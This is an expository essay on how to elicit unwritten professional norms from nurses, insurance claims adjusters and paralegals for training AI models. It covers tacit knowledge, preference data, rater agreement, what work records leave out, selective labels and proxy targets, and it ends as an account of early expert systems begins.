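# Eliciting unwritten professional norms for AI training

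## Unwritten norms and how models learn from human judgement

Nurses, insurance claims adjusters, paralegals and many other workers judge cases every day. They follow written rules, such as protocols, policy wordings and codes of conduct, and also unwritten norms. An unwritten norm is a standard that no document states but that practitioners (the people who do the job) apply when judging a case and expect each other to apply. Newcomers pick up these norms from colleagues over months or years. A language model learns mainly from text, so it can learn an unwritten norm only by inference. Elicitation is any planned procedure for getting practitioners to reveal how they judge. Engineers first used it on a large scale to build the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, and AI developers now pay practitioners for similar work.

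### Three cases

Many hospitals score patients' vital signs to catch deterioration early. In the Capital Region of Denmark, nurses give points for breathing rate, oxygen, temperature, blood pressure, pulse and consciousness, then add them up to get an early warning score between 0 and 20. Under the written rule, the nurse in charge must inform the on-call doctor at a score of 3, and the doctor must assess the patient. In *Barriers and facilitating factors related to use of early warning score*, Petersen, Rasmussen and Rydahl-Hansen (2017) asked 18 nurses from two acute wards of a Copenhagen hospital whether they followed this rule. One said no, another said "Never", and a third said only on arrival. Nurses on the medical ward typically waited for a score of 7 to 9. Surgical nurses called sooner and saw a score of around 4 as high risk, partly because their ward had fewer frail, elderly patients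 and partly because they wanted surgeons to hear early about anyone who might need an operation.

The answer in this case depends on a threshold that varies by ward and on whether the nurse has something concrete to report. One nurse expected a doctor to come for a specific finding but not for a score of 3 alone. Nurses often described their worry as a gut feeling or sixth sense, but closer questioning usually showed that it was based on skin colour, sweating, the pattern of breathing or the patient's own report of distress. Each of these is a cue, something a practitioner notices in a case that changes the judgement. The scoring table is built in a way that misses some cues. It gives any breathing rate above 24 a minute the maximum three points, so a patient's score stays the same when the rate climbs from 25 to 44. *When Nurses Worry*, an analysis of nurses' intuition, warns more generally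 that relying on scores risks overlooking what nurses know from experience. Cues can also be reasons to leave a patient alone. Nurses observed for *A qualitative exploration of escalation of care in the acute ward setting* justified inaction by saying that the readings were usual for that patient.

None of this makes the nurses' norm a good one. Petersen and colleagues point to earlier research in which only 0.41% of patients scoring 3 to 6 died within 48 hours of admission. But there are so many of these patients that they account for almost 40% of all deaths within that period. The nurses are right that each patient is at low risk, but across the ward these risks add up to harm that no single nurse would notice. The Petersen study covers one hospital, and head nurses nominated the participants, so the exact thresholds probably do not hold elsewhere.

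A claims adjuster decides for an insurer whether to pay for a loss, and how much. Under the standard American homeowners policy, someone who loses belongings must submit an inventory and attach the bills and receipts that justify the figures, but hardly anyone has them all. *Duties After a Loss* (Barlow, 2015), a column for the claims trade, describes an insurer that wanted a receipt or matching bank statement for a pair of flip flops. Barlow thinks an insurer should pay a cooperative claimant who has tried their best, unless there is a question of fraud, and she notes that many insurers accept affidavits from people who can vouch for the claimant. This is one writer's opinion, and a subscriber had told her that the practice of demanding strict proof was spreading.

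Two British rulings show the same gap between a written clause and the judgement needed to apply it. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6062649*, a 2026 decision by the body that settles complaints against insurers, concerns a man who lost photographic equipment and jewellery in a burglary and lacked proof of purchase for some of it. The policy allowed the insurer to demand proof of ownership. The ombudsman called the case finely balanced but told the insurer to pay for the unproven items worth less than £500 each. The insurer did not doubt the burglary or the man's honesty, and it had already accepted similar items. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5576328* (2025), which involved a nearly identical clause, the ombudsman thought it reasonable for the insurer to refuse the claim. The claimant had inherited jewellery worth about £20,000 and could offer only two photographs of his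 late mother wearing it, one of which the insurer found too grainy. The two cases differ in the value at stake, the proof available for comparable items and the strength of the other evidence, and the clauses give no weight to any of these factors.

An ombudsman reasons in public and after the event, so these rulings show a standard that adjusters answer to, but only indirectly show how adjusters think. There is some reason to expect that adjusters have standards of their own. The sociologist H. Laurence Ross argued in *Insurance Claims Complaints* that they have discretion because they work far from supervision, "rather than by design", and that outcomes in such jobs differ systematically from what formal law alone would predict.

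A paralegal does legal work that a lawyer delegates and remains responsible for. The American Bar Association's *ABA Model Guidelines for the Utilization of Paralegal Services* (2018) let a lawyer delegate most tasks, but not giving a client a legal opinion, setting fees or taking on a client. The code of the American paralegal association NALA (2023) requires paralegals to use discretion and professional judgement without rendering "independent legal judgment" in the attorney's place. Neither document is much help to a paralegal who has read 3,000 pages of medical records and must decide what to show the attorney, and when.

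In Attorney at Law Magazine's *Some Tips and Tricks for the Litigation Paralegal*, a working paralegal advises keeping a folder of "Hot Docs" so that the attorney can see before a deposition what the paralegal thought really important. The same column recommends timing questions to each attorney's habits, such as not asking one before he has had his coffee or another at 5:30 if she has to collect her children by six. *Reciprocal Emotion Management*, a study of private law firms, also identifies a norm that paralegals who want to appear professional defer to attorneys and accept that attorneys do not defer in return. The norm is therefore roughly that a paralegal should raise what the attorney would be sorry to have missed, at a moment when the attorney can take it in, and without seeming to decide the legal point. That wording is a reconstruction from thin evidence, much thinner than the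 evidence on nurses. NALA does acknowledge in its code that other rules "of equal importance" may exist.

### Why norms stay unwritten

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses but has not put into words, and may be unable to. It only partly overlaps with unwritten norms. The Copenhagen nurses' threshold was unwritten, but they could state it in a word as soon as someone asked. A nurse's ability to recognize when a patient looks alarming is a better example of tacit knowledge.

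The term "tacit knowledge" comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell." *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) offers some recent support from mathematics tutoring. Guidance that a language model derived from recorded tutoring exchanges helped novice tutors more than the steps that expert tutors described in interviews. The experts evidently put something into their answers to pupils that they left out when describing their method.

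Polanyi's line does not explain why people cannot tell what they know, and the reasons matter to anyone planning an interview. The sociologist Harry Collins distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge (Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*).

Relational tacit knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason". Someone is keeping a secret, or does not mention something because they do not realise the other person needs to know it, which Collins calls "mismatched saliences". Somatic tacit knowledge belongs to the body. The usual example, also given in the publisher's summary at Chicago Reference, is balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and a person can have it only by sharing in the group's life. Collins gives the example of a master baker. A machine can take over much of the baking, but not the judgement of how far a finished loaf may vary and still be acceptable.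 He also imagines a martial artist who wins by hitting the opponent over the head with a baseball bat. The blow works, but it is not a right move, because what counts as a right move depends on the group's criteria.

Collins holds that people can in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but not collective knowledge, "as far as we can foresee". The three kinds usually occur together, and they all feel the same to someone who lacks the knowledge.

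His division suggests four reasons why a norm goes unwritten. Two come from the relational kind, because an interviewer faces different obstacles when nobody has asked about a norm and when people keep it secret.

Some norms are unwritten because nobody has asked about them. Practitioners assume that everyone knows them or that no outsider would care. Interviewers can elicit these norms easily, and the main difficulty is thinking of the questions.

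Other norms would be awkward or risky to write down. A nurse who recorded that the ward ignores scores of 3 would be documenting a breach of protocol. Many of the nurses whom Petersen and colleagues interviewed avoided calling the hospital's emergency team on their own initiative because its members had made them or their colleagues feel stupid, and no hospital would write that into its escalation rules. People will often say things that they would not put in writing under their own name, so interviews can reach these norms too if the practitioner trusts the interviewer to keep them anonymous. The Copenhagen nurses spoke this openly in front of an intensive care doctor after being promised anonymity.

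A norm may also have become automatic. Such norms are the closest match to somatic knowledge, but only a loose one, because noticing that a patient looks grey is trained perception rather than a bodily skill like balance. Interviews can partly uncover these norms. When asked about particular patients, the nurses moved from citing "gut feeling" to describing skin colour and sweating. It is harder to establish whether the cues people name are the ones that actually influence their judgement. Even if somatic knowledge can be explained in principle, the person who has it may not be able to explain it.

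Finally, a norm may exist only in the group's shared practice. One example is how valuable a necklace must be before an adjuster should insist on papers. In the Financial Ombudsman Service case where the decision shifted from the policy's clause to the circumstances, the ombudsman set no figure and wrote that she might decide differently about a similar item in another complaint. Interviews are least effective for this kind of norm. One practitioner can give only one member's version of the practice. A dozen can judge the same set of cases, and a pattern may emerge from their verdicts, but the rule behind it may not exist in a form that anyone could state.

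### Demonstrations, preference pairs and rubrics

Once practitioners have revealed how they judge, developers can turn the result into training data in three main forms.

A demonstration is a practitioner's own response to a case, such as the message a nurse sends to the doctor or the letter an adjuster writes to a claimant. Training makes the model more likely to produce that response when given the case. However, a demonstration shows what the practitioner did but not why. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), which proposes a framework for AI agents under human direction, describes recovering a professional's method from observation as an ill-posed inverse problem, meaning that many different accounts of the method fit any finite set of observations. Suppose a surgical nurse phones about a patient who scores 4. The nurse may have called because 4 is the ward's threshold, because the patient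 was sweating, or because the doctor on call was one the nurse knew and liked, which the Copenhagen nurses said made them more willing to call. The call fits all three explanations, and further examples help only if they vary the cue that matters.

A preference pair is two responses to the same case, with a record of which one a judge prefers. One pair might concern the patient whose breathing rate has risen from 25 to 44 while the score has stayed at 3. In response A, the nurse phones the doctor and mentions the breathing rate first. In response B, the nurse plans another set of readings in an hour. A practitioner who picks A conveys something about the cue without having to name it.

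To learn from such choices, developers usually rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden score, r, and that the gap between two scores fixes the odds of the choice:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

The probability is 0.5 if the scores are equal, about 0.73 if A is ahead by 1, and about 0.95 if A is ahead by 3. It depends only on the gap between the scores, so a score of 5 can't be interpreted without another score to compare it to.

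A reward model supplies these scores. It takes a case and a response and returns a single number. During training it scores both responses in a pair, the formula converts the gap into a probability, and the training procedure penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the judge's choice. If the judge chose A, the penalty is about 1.31 when the model scored A lower by 1, and about 0.31 when it scored A higher by 1. Over thousands of pairs, this raises the scores of the kind of response that judges prefer. Developers then use the reward model to score the output of a second model and train that model towards higher scores. A limited number of human choices therefore governs behaviour on any number of new cases. When those cases are unlike anything the judges saw, the score is an extrapolation.

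The formula also places all responses to a case on one scale, which can hide a split between groups. For example, seven medical nurses and three surgical nurses might judge a patient who scores 4, with all the medical nurses preferring to wait and all the surgical nurses preferring to call. If the case description leaves out the ward, the best fit is a gap of about 0.85 in favour of waiting, a mild preference that none of the ten nurses holds.

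A rubric is a list of written criteria, often weighted, for scoring a response. For a theft claim, a response might gain two points for asking what other evidence the claimant has and lose three for refusing payment solely because receipts are missing. Either a person or a large language model, called an LLM judge, can do the scoring. Because the criteria are written, a norm that people follow automatically can enter a rubric only after someone has put it into words, whereas a preference pair can reflect the norm without anyone stating it.

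### Measuring agreement

Before training on anyone's judgements, developers need to know whether practitioners agree with each other. The raw percentage of matching answers is misleading, because two people who both say "wait" most of the time will often match by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Chance agreement is the product of the two raters' rates of saying "call" plus the product of their rates of saying "wait". The table gives two invented examples in which two nurses each judge 100 cases.

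| | Calls are common | Calls are rare |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "call" | 20 | 0 |
| Only the first nurse says "call" | 10 | 10 |
| Only the second nurse says "call" | 10 | 10 |
| Both say "wait" | 60 | 80 |
| Observed agreement | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Chance agreement | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Kappa | 0.52 | −0.11 |

In both columns, the nurses agree on 80 of 100 cases. Where calls are common, each nurse says "call" 30% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58, and kappa is a moderate 0.52. Where calls are rare, the nurses never say "call" for the same patient, and kappa is below zero.

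A low kappa does not show why the raters disagreed. They may have been careless, the case descriptions may have left out a cue that both needed, or the raters may come from wards with different norms. Kappa also measures only agreement, so two nurses who both wait for a score of 7 will have a kappa of 1 whether or not waiting is safe.

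## What work records omit and what a model learns from them alone

Hospitals, insurers and law firms already hold years of work records, meaning any digital traces a job leaves, such as chart entries, claim file notes, emails and time entries. Training a model on these records costs much less than paying practitioners to explain how they work, and the records show what people did at the time, which an interview may not. But staff write records to get through a shift, bill a client or satisfy an auditor, and these purposes determine what staff leave out.

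### How staff make records

The sociologist Harold Garfinkel ran into the problem when he tried to use a psychiatric outpatient clinic's folders to find out how the clinic chose which applicants to treat. *„Gute“ organisatorische Gründe für „schlechte“ Krankenakten* (Garfinkel, 2000), the German translation of a chapter he wrote with Egon Bittner for a 1967 book, describes the attempt. After a first look at what they could and could not get from the folders, the researchers raised the requirement for coders to a completed degree in sociology and allowed them to draw inferences. In other words, the coders had to know a good deal about clinics before they could get data about this one from the folders.

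The English title refers to "good" organizational reasons for "bad" clinic records, and Garfinkel argued that the staff were not being careless. Filling in a form took time, and nobody might ever need the information. The colleagues who did read the folders knew the clinic and often the patient, so a few words were enough for them. Staff also had to be able to show later, if asked, that they had treated the patient properly. Garfinkel therefore distinguished two ways to read a folder. A stranger can read it as an actuarial record, from which to calculate rates, or an insider can read it as evidence that clinic and patient kept to their side of a therapeutic contract. The folders worked well for insiders but poorly for strangers, and a developer who turns records into training data is in the stranger's position.

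Hospital charts have changed a great deal since then, but many still depend on what the reader knows. Under charting by exception, nurses write details only about abnormal findings. Houston Methodist's *Charting by Exception Overview* tells staff to enter "WDL", for "within defined limits", when an assessment is in range, and to leave the detailed fields closed. This saves time, but a patient who looks well gets the same entry as one who looks slightly off but is still within the limits. The College of Registered Nurses of Manitoba (2020) offers a sample note that reads "Daughter c/o constipation. Client concurs. Day 1 protocol", where "c/o" means "complains of". A reader can't be sure who is constipated or, without the protocol, what the nurse did about it. The college still considers the method sound if staff also have current assessments, clinical protocols and clear criteria. If a dataset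 contains the note without those documents, much of the note's meaning is lost.

*The Golden Rule for AI Model Inputs of Nurse-Generated Data* (Rossetti, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes for developers the problems that templates also add. Some hospitals have nurses chart only abnormal findings and others make them confirm every normal one, so an empty field can mean "normal" in one hospital and "not done" in another. The exported data may not show which rule applied. Some fields stay hidden until the nurse fills in another field. Others are "hard stops" that block the nurse until she enters a value, even if none of the options fits the patient. A gap may also have nothing to do with the patient. A nurse who has just treated one patient may run to another's cardiac arrest and spend the next hour there, and the first patient's chart won't show why it is incomplete.

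Nurses write down some of what the medical record omits, but they keep it elsewhere. In *Recordkeeping Practices of Nurses in Hospitals*, Ngin distinguishes administrative recordkeeping, most of which enters the medical record, from clinical recordkeeping, most of which does not. Nurses found the clinical kind more useful in their work.

Claims adjusters have a different reason to leave things out of their notes, which is that a claimant who sues may obtain them. In the United States, the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure protect documents that an insurer prepares in anticipation of litigation, but courts often don't extend that protection to notes from ordinary claims handling. An adjuster therefore has good reason to write "receipts requested 3 March, none received" and to leave out "she seems honest and I would pay". Any estimate of how much this changes real notes is a guess from the incentives,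 but the effect is probably not small.

Gaps in work records also limit what text analysis can recover. *LLMs for unstructured claims data* (Lieberthal, 2026), a set of slides for a project funded by the Casualty Actuarial Society, describes language models that turn adjusters' notes, phone transcripts and claimants' statements into variables such as injury severity and litigation risk, each with a written rationale. Two clinicians rated the results above 4 out of 5 on average, although their ratings differed by two points or more on 19% of items. But a language model wrote the adjusters' notes used in the test, so the scores measure how well a model extracts what a note contains but not what real adjusters leave out.

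Paralegals may leave the least evidence of their judgement. Someone who spends a day on 3,000 pages of medical records might enter "Review medical records, 6.4 hours", worded for the client who pays the bill. If the attorney then cuts a paragraph from the paralegal's summary, the file holds both versions but doesn't show whether she cut it because it was irrelevant, because it would help the other side or because she disliked the wording. A folder of "Hot Docs" is better evidence because it shows which documents the paralegal thought were important, but it doesn't record why.

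### Auditing a set of records

Before paying for training or interviews, a developer can shadow a shift, list the cues the practitioner uses, and count how many appear in the records. This measures how much of the job's judgement the records contain.

The audit should concern one decision, such as whether to call the doctor. The observer follows a nurse and writes down what she looks at, hears or feels each time the decision comes up, including when she does nothing. A short question soon afterwards ("What made you leave him for now?") brings out cues that an onlooker would miss. The observer should mark which cues came from watching and which from the answer, since answers are less reliable. Collecting the scraps of paper that nurses carry, with their permission, also helps, because Ngin found the useful notes there.

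After the shift, a second person searches the file for each cue. This person should use the exported data that the model would receive, since a nurse's screen may show more, and should ask a nurse where staff on that ward enter each kind of information. Rossetti and colleagues warn that hospitals often store one clinical concept in several places. An invented result for one patient might look like this:

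| What the nurse noticed | Where it appears in the file |
|---|---|
| Breathing rate up from 20 to 26 | Structured field |
| Grey, damp skin | Nowhere |
| Talkative yesterday, silent today | Nowhere (on the nurse's handover sheet) |
| His wife thinks he is "not himself" | Free-text comment, entered after the call |
| A vague unease, so she took a second set of readings | Only in the time stamps |

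On a strict count, the file contains one of the five cues. The wife's remark would make two, but the nurse typed it after deciding, when she was justifying the call. A model that predicts calls from that remark would be using information that was not in the file when she decided. The time stamps reflect unease but do not show its cause. It is best to report these categories separately. Garfinkel's coders filled gaps by inference, and an auditor who does the same will overestimate how complete the file is.

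The share of cues on file also overstates how completely the file documents decisions. Suppose a file contains 80% of all cues, each decision rests on four of them, and the gaps fall at random. All four cues will then be on file for only about 41% of decisions (0.8⁴). An auditor should therefore also count the decisions for which the file contains every cue that mattered.

Observing one shift is not enough, because nights differ from days and nurses differ from one another. People may also follow the protocol more closely than usual when someone is watching. Even so, a few days of observation would show whether the main obstacle is a missing field, which a hospital could add, or a judgement that nobody writes down.

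### Hidden cues

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients with identical charts, 100 look wrong to the nurse in a way the chart has no field for. She calls the doctor for 90 of those 100. She also calls for 45 of the other 900, again for reasons missing from the chart. That makes 135 calls, or 13.5% of patients.

A model that learns only from the charts cannot tell these patients apart. Its best forecast gives each of them a 13.5% chance of a call, which matches the overall rate of calls. But if the model calls at that rate, its calls fall at random, and it reaches 13 or 14 of the 100 patients who look wrong, while the nurse reached 90. If the model calls only when a call is more likely than not, it never calls.

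| | Nurse | Model calling at 13.5% | Model that never calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls for the 100 who look wrong | 90 | 13.5 | 0 |
| Calls for the other 900 | 45 | 121.5 | 0 |
| Agreement with the nurse | | 77% | 86.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | | 0 | 0 |

A bigger dataset or a more capable model would not help, because a million identical charts contain no more information about how the patients looked than a thousand do. The raw agreement rate would not reveal the fault, since a model that never calls would still match the nurse 86.5% of the time. The example covers only imitation and does not establish whether the nurse is right, so a model that copied her perfectly would also copy any harmful custom.

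In this example, the model cannot tell patients apart without the missing cue, but it is not systematically wrong. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) describes a worse problem in models that use an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, to detect acute coronary syndrome. This is a group of conditions in which the heart suddenly gets too little blood. Some appear clearly on an ECG, but others, such as unstable angina, can occur with a normal one. Doctors confirm the diagnosis with an invasive test, and choose whom to test partly based on symptoms and blood results that an ECG model does not receive.

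A calculation with the probabilities from the paper's own simulation shows what goes wrong. Assume that 200 of every 1,000 patients have a form of the disease that is invisible on an ECG. Among 1,000 patients with a normal ECG, doctors test 163 of those 200, because most have worrying symptoms, but only 108 of the other 800. The tested group is therefore full of sick people with normal ECGs. Among patients with an alarming ECG, doctors test 90% whatever the symptoms. Adding the visible form of the disease, which affects 5% of the remaining patients with a normal ECG and 35% of those with an alarming one, gives these rates:

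| | Disease among tested patients | Disease among untested patients |
|---|---|---|
| Normal ECG | 62% | 10% |
| Alarming ECG | 48% | 48% |

A model trained on tested patients correctly learns that a normal ECG goes with more disease. For untested patients this is backwards.

Schubert and colleagues found the same pattern in hospital data. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who does not, so 0.5 is guessing. They trained three models on patients who had undergone the invasive test, and these scored 0.740 to 0.770 at predicting which of those patients would have a blocked artery treated. For untested patients, the researchers checked the models against deaths and other major cardiac events within 30 days, and the scores fell to between 0.381 and 0.478. Some drop was expected because the two outcomes differ,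 but scores below chance are harder to explain that way. Comparing training targets points to the hidden cue. A model trained to predict only blocked-artery heart attacks, which leave clear marks on an ECG, scored 0.709 on the same untested patients, while one trained to predict unstable angina scored 0.310.

Statisticians often correct an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to the kinds of cases it underrepresents. In the simulation, weights based on the ECG alone did not prevent the reversal. Weights based on the doctors' true reasons for testing prevented it, but calculating them requires already knowing the hidden cue.

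### Outcomes that exist only for some cases

The heart study combines a hidden cue with selective labels, which arise when people's decisions determine which outcomes can be observed. The usual example is bail. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that a defendant whom a judge detains before trial cannot miss a court date or commit another crime, so the outcome a risk model should predict is missing for the people judges thought risky. The three jobs here have similar gaps. An insurer discovers fraud mostly in the claims that adjusters chose to investigate. An attorney forms no opinion of a document that the paralegal never passed on. If a nurse calls and the doctor treats the patient, nobody learns whether the patient would have recovered anyway.

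*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named the problem and proposed a partial remedy called contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose one judge releases 90% of defendants, another releases 80%, and both get similar cases. The outcomes are known for everyone the lenient judge released. A researcher can let a model pick more of them to detain until the release rate falls to 80%, then compare the crime rate among those still released with the rate among those the stricter judge released. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) applied this reasoning to New York City bail records and estimated that a model could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime.

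That is a strong result for learning from records, because judges can observe defendants in court and pick up cues that the records omit. But it depends on similar cases reaching strict and lenient judges. The surgical nurses in Copenhagen were also quicker to call than the medical nurses, but the two wards had different patients, so a developer could not use one ward's outcomes to fill in the other's. Bail also has an outcome that a court can record, while no later event settles whether an adjuster was right to accept a photograph as proof of ownership.

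*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) is more explicit about the limits. It covers cases where the decision-maker has information that was not recorded. Without further assumptions, its results give only a range for how well a model would do. To get a single figure, a researcher has to assume that chance determines whose outcome is observed among people with the same recorded data. In the example of the thousand patients, the researcher would have to assume that the nurse chose at random whom to call among patients with the same recorded data.

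Another response is to ask expert practitioners. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) concerns predictions of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions leave some patients with no observed outcome. The researchers scored the model in the usual way where the outcome was certain, and used experts' estimates of what would have happened where it was not. They describe these estimates as imperfect guesses, but they needed them because they could not fully evaluate the model from hospital records alone.

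### Recorded stand-ins for the real aim

Even a complete set of outcomes may measure the wrong thing. The standard example is a commercial algorithm examined in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019). Health systems used it to choose patients for a programme of extra care, which should go to those with the greatest health needs. Need is hard to find in a database, so the developers trained the algorithm to predict each patient's future costs.

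The algorithm predicted costs well, but less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care, so it gave them lower scores. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients. The researchers calculated that removing this gap would raise the share of enrolled patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. When they worked with the manufacturer on a target that combined health with cost, the measured bias fell by 84%.

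Better cost records would not have helped, because the mistake was choosing to predict cost. The manufacturer could correct it because the same database also held the number of chronic illnesses, a closer measure of need. Work records seldom contain a similar alternative measure for unwritten norms. A claims database contains the sum the insurer paid and whether the claimant accepted it, and Lieberthal lists settlement likelihood among the variables to extract. A model that learned to maximise settlements would learn what tired claimants put up with, which is quite different from what a fair adjuster would offer. Paralegals' billed hours are easy to find but are a poor measure of whether the attorney got the right page in time.

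The difficulty remains in the heart study, where Schubert and colleagues used treatment of a blocked artery as a proxy for disease in tested patients and major cardiac events as a proxy for missed disease in untested patients. They acknowledge that some missed cases never lead to such an event and that some events have other causes.

### Care processes that look like facts about patients

A laboratory result is evidence about a patient's body and also evidence that someone thought the test worth ordering. Agniel, Kohane and Weber separated the two in *Biases in electronic health record data due to processes within the healthcare system* (2018), using the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of 272 laboratory tests, the presence of an order was associated with whether the patient was alive three years later, regardless of the result. They could compare timing with results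 for 174 tests, and in 118 of these the time of the order predicted survival better than the result did.

Doctors can easily explain the pattern. Routine blood tests happen at regular hours, so a test at three in the morning usually means that somebody was worried about the patient. A model trained on these records will treat the odd hour as if it were a symptom. This works only while staff keep behaving the same way. If the hospital starts doing routine tests at night, the hour will no longer help predict illness, even though the patients are as ill as before.

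Rossetti and colleagues show how easily such changes happen. Suppose everyone in a hospital knows that "10 North" is the cancer ward, so a researcher identifies cancer patients by their beds. If a pipe bursts and the patients spend two months on 10 South, the researcher will miss them. Software updates can also change fields monthly, and over the years staff move the same information from one field to another. A model that learns norms from these records may mistake an effect of the building or the software for a standard of the profession.

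### What records capture well

The traces that Agniel and colleagues describe as a source of bias are also a source of information. The strongest evidence for learning from records comes from CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs, or registered nurses), an early warning system that deliberately uses these traces to look for signs of worry in how nurses chart. Concerned nurses "change how they measure the patient", according to CU Anschutz's *Nurses power AI model to improve care of hospitalized patients*. They may take readings more often or at unusual times, or add comments that no rule requires. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* reports that CONCERN turns such patterns into an hourly risk score for the whole care team.

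*Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*, an earlier paper on the method, explains why it is needed. Nurses write their concerns in comments that colleagues rarely open. On paper charts, they could circle a value in red or put a coloured sheet at the front, but electronic records have no equally visible substitute.

The team tested the system in a cluster-randomised trial, assigning whole hospital units to either the score or usual care. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tool captures all-cause deteriorations, lowers risk of death by 35%* reports that the trial ran for a year on 74 units in two health systems and covered 60,893 hospital encounters, about half of them with the system. Patients whose teams had the score had a 35.6% lower risk of death, 11.2% shorter stays and a 7.5% lower risk of sepsis. They also had a 24.9% higher risk of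 an unanticipated transfer to intensive care, according to Columbia DBMI's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)*. The trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, had listed such transfers among the bad outcomes that the system should reduce. Since deaths fell, staff were probably moving patients earlier, but the team did not predict this increase in transfers.

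These large effects, from a randomised trial, show that charts contain some of nurses' unwritten judgement. Adding invented numbers to the earlier example shows how much a model could recover from such traces. Suppose the nurse takes an extra set of readings for 80 of the 100 patients who look wrong and for 90 of the other 900. The charts now differ, and a model can learn that calls are much more common among the 170 patients with extra readings. If it makes its 135 calls within this group, it reaches about 64 of the 100 who look wrong, up from 13 or 14 when the charts were identical.

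The gain depends on a nurse having first looked at the patient. CONCERN detects that she is worried but not what worries her, so it could not replace her at the bedside or teach a new nurse what to look for. Sarah Rossetti, who led the work, said that it "would not work without the decisions and expert opinions of nurses' data inputs". Extra charting suggests concern, but thin charting doesn't reliably show a lack of it, because the patient may be calm or the nurse may be busy with an emergency next door.

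In a study published in *Science* in October 2026, Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO worked through 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* by asking questions and ordering tests. It diagnosed 83% correctly, against 36% for physicians with reference works and 22% for physicians without. On more typical emergency cases it scored 80% and the physicians 47%, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). The comparison was with individual doctors, not specialist teams. Still, when a model can request the relevant findings, it can choose and interpret them better than most generalists.

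The benchmark's design ensures that findings are available. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the system, describes a second language model that acts as gatekeeper. It holds the full published case, including the diagnosis, and releases a finding only in answer to a specific question. At first it replied "Not Available" when the case did not cover a question, but the player could infer from this that the question was off track. The researchers therefore had it invent a result consistent with the rest of the case. That was a sensible fix for a test of reasoning, but it means that every question gets an answer. The real findings had also already been selected by a doctor who noticed them, thought them worth writing down and knew how the case ended.

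Dominic King of Microsoft made a similar criticism of older tests that give a model all the information at once. "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary," he told Reuters, in KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). Microsoft next plans to study the system with patients in emergency waiting rooms in Boston. Nobody will have written up their cases beforehand, so the study should better show how much of the 83% depends on someone else having noticed the cues.

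### Recording more of the work

One response to staff writing too little down is to record their work automatically. Hospitals increasingly feed readings from monitors straight into the chart, and some use ambient listening, in which software records the bedside conversation and drafts a note from it. For office work, developers can record the screen and every click and keystroke.

Recording more of the work can capture hidden cues. If a camera captured the look that worries the nurse, a model could learn that she calls about 90% of patients who have it and 5% of those who do not, and could match her without any explanation. A microphone would pick up the wife saying that her husband was not himself. Screen recording would show an adjuster opening the photographs twice before paying, or a paralegal going back to page 1,140 after reading page 2,300. Cho and colleagues found that mathematics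 tutors' recorded exchanges yielded better guidance than interviews with the tutors, which supports this approach, and language models can sometimes infer an expert's rules from such material. But a transcript of tutoring by text leaves out very little, because the tutor and pupil do almost everything in writing, while an audio recording would miss a nurse who glances at a patient, decides that he is fine and walks on.

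A recording, like any demonstration, doesn't include the person's reasons. *OpenCUA* (2025), an open project for training agents that operate computers, collected recordings of people doing tasks in more than 200 applications and websites, then had a language model write the missing reasoning for the recorded steps. For booking a flight or formatting a table, a plausible reason is probably close to the true one. But an adjuster who pays a claim without receipts may have been persuaded by the photographs, the claimant's manner on the phone or the small sum involved. If the language model supplies the most plausible of these, an agent trained on the result will learn that guess as if it were the adjuster's norm.

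Better recording would leave most of the other failures in place. A perfect video of the nurse calling the doctor doesn't show what would have happened if she hadn't called. If a firm rewards its model for settlements, adding keystrokes to the input doesn't change what the model is trained to achieve. More detailed recording may even increase the amount of process that a model can learn as if it were substance, since a screen log is full of habits that exist only because the software is slow or the form is badly designed.

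Staff may also behave differently when they know they are being recorded. The Copenhagen nurses spoke openly because they were promised anonymity, which staff do not have when their employer records them. Garfinkel's clinicians kept their folders with later questions in mind. A nurse or adjuster whose employer stores every word and keystroke has at least as much reason to be careful, and can have the frank conversation in the corridor, where it won't be recorded.

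## What the builders of expert systems learned about questioning experts

In 1965, a group at Stanford began work on DENDRAL, a program that inferred the structure of a molecule from the output of a mass spectrometer. AI researchers at the time were mostly looking for general methods of reasoning. The group, led by the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum with Joshua Lederberg and Bruce Buchanan, came to think that general methods were too weak and that a program does well mainly because it contains a specialist's knowledge. An expert system is a program built on that principle, so somebody has to get the knowledge out of the specialist.

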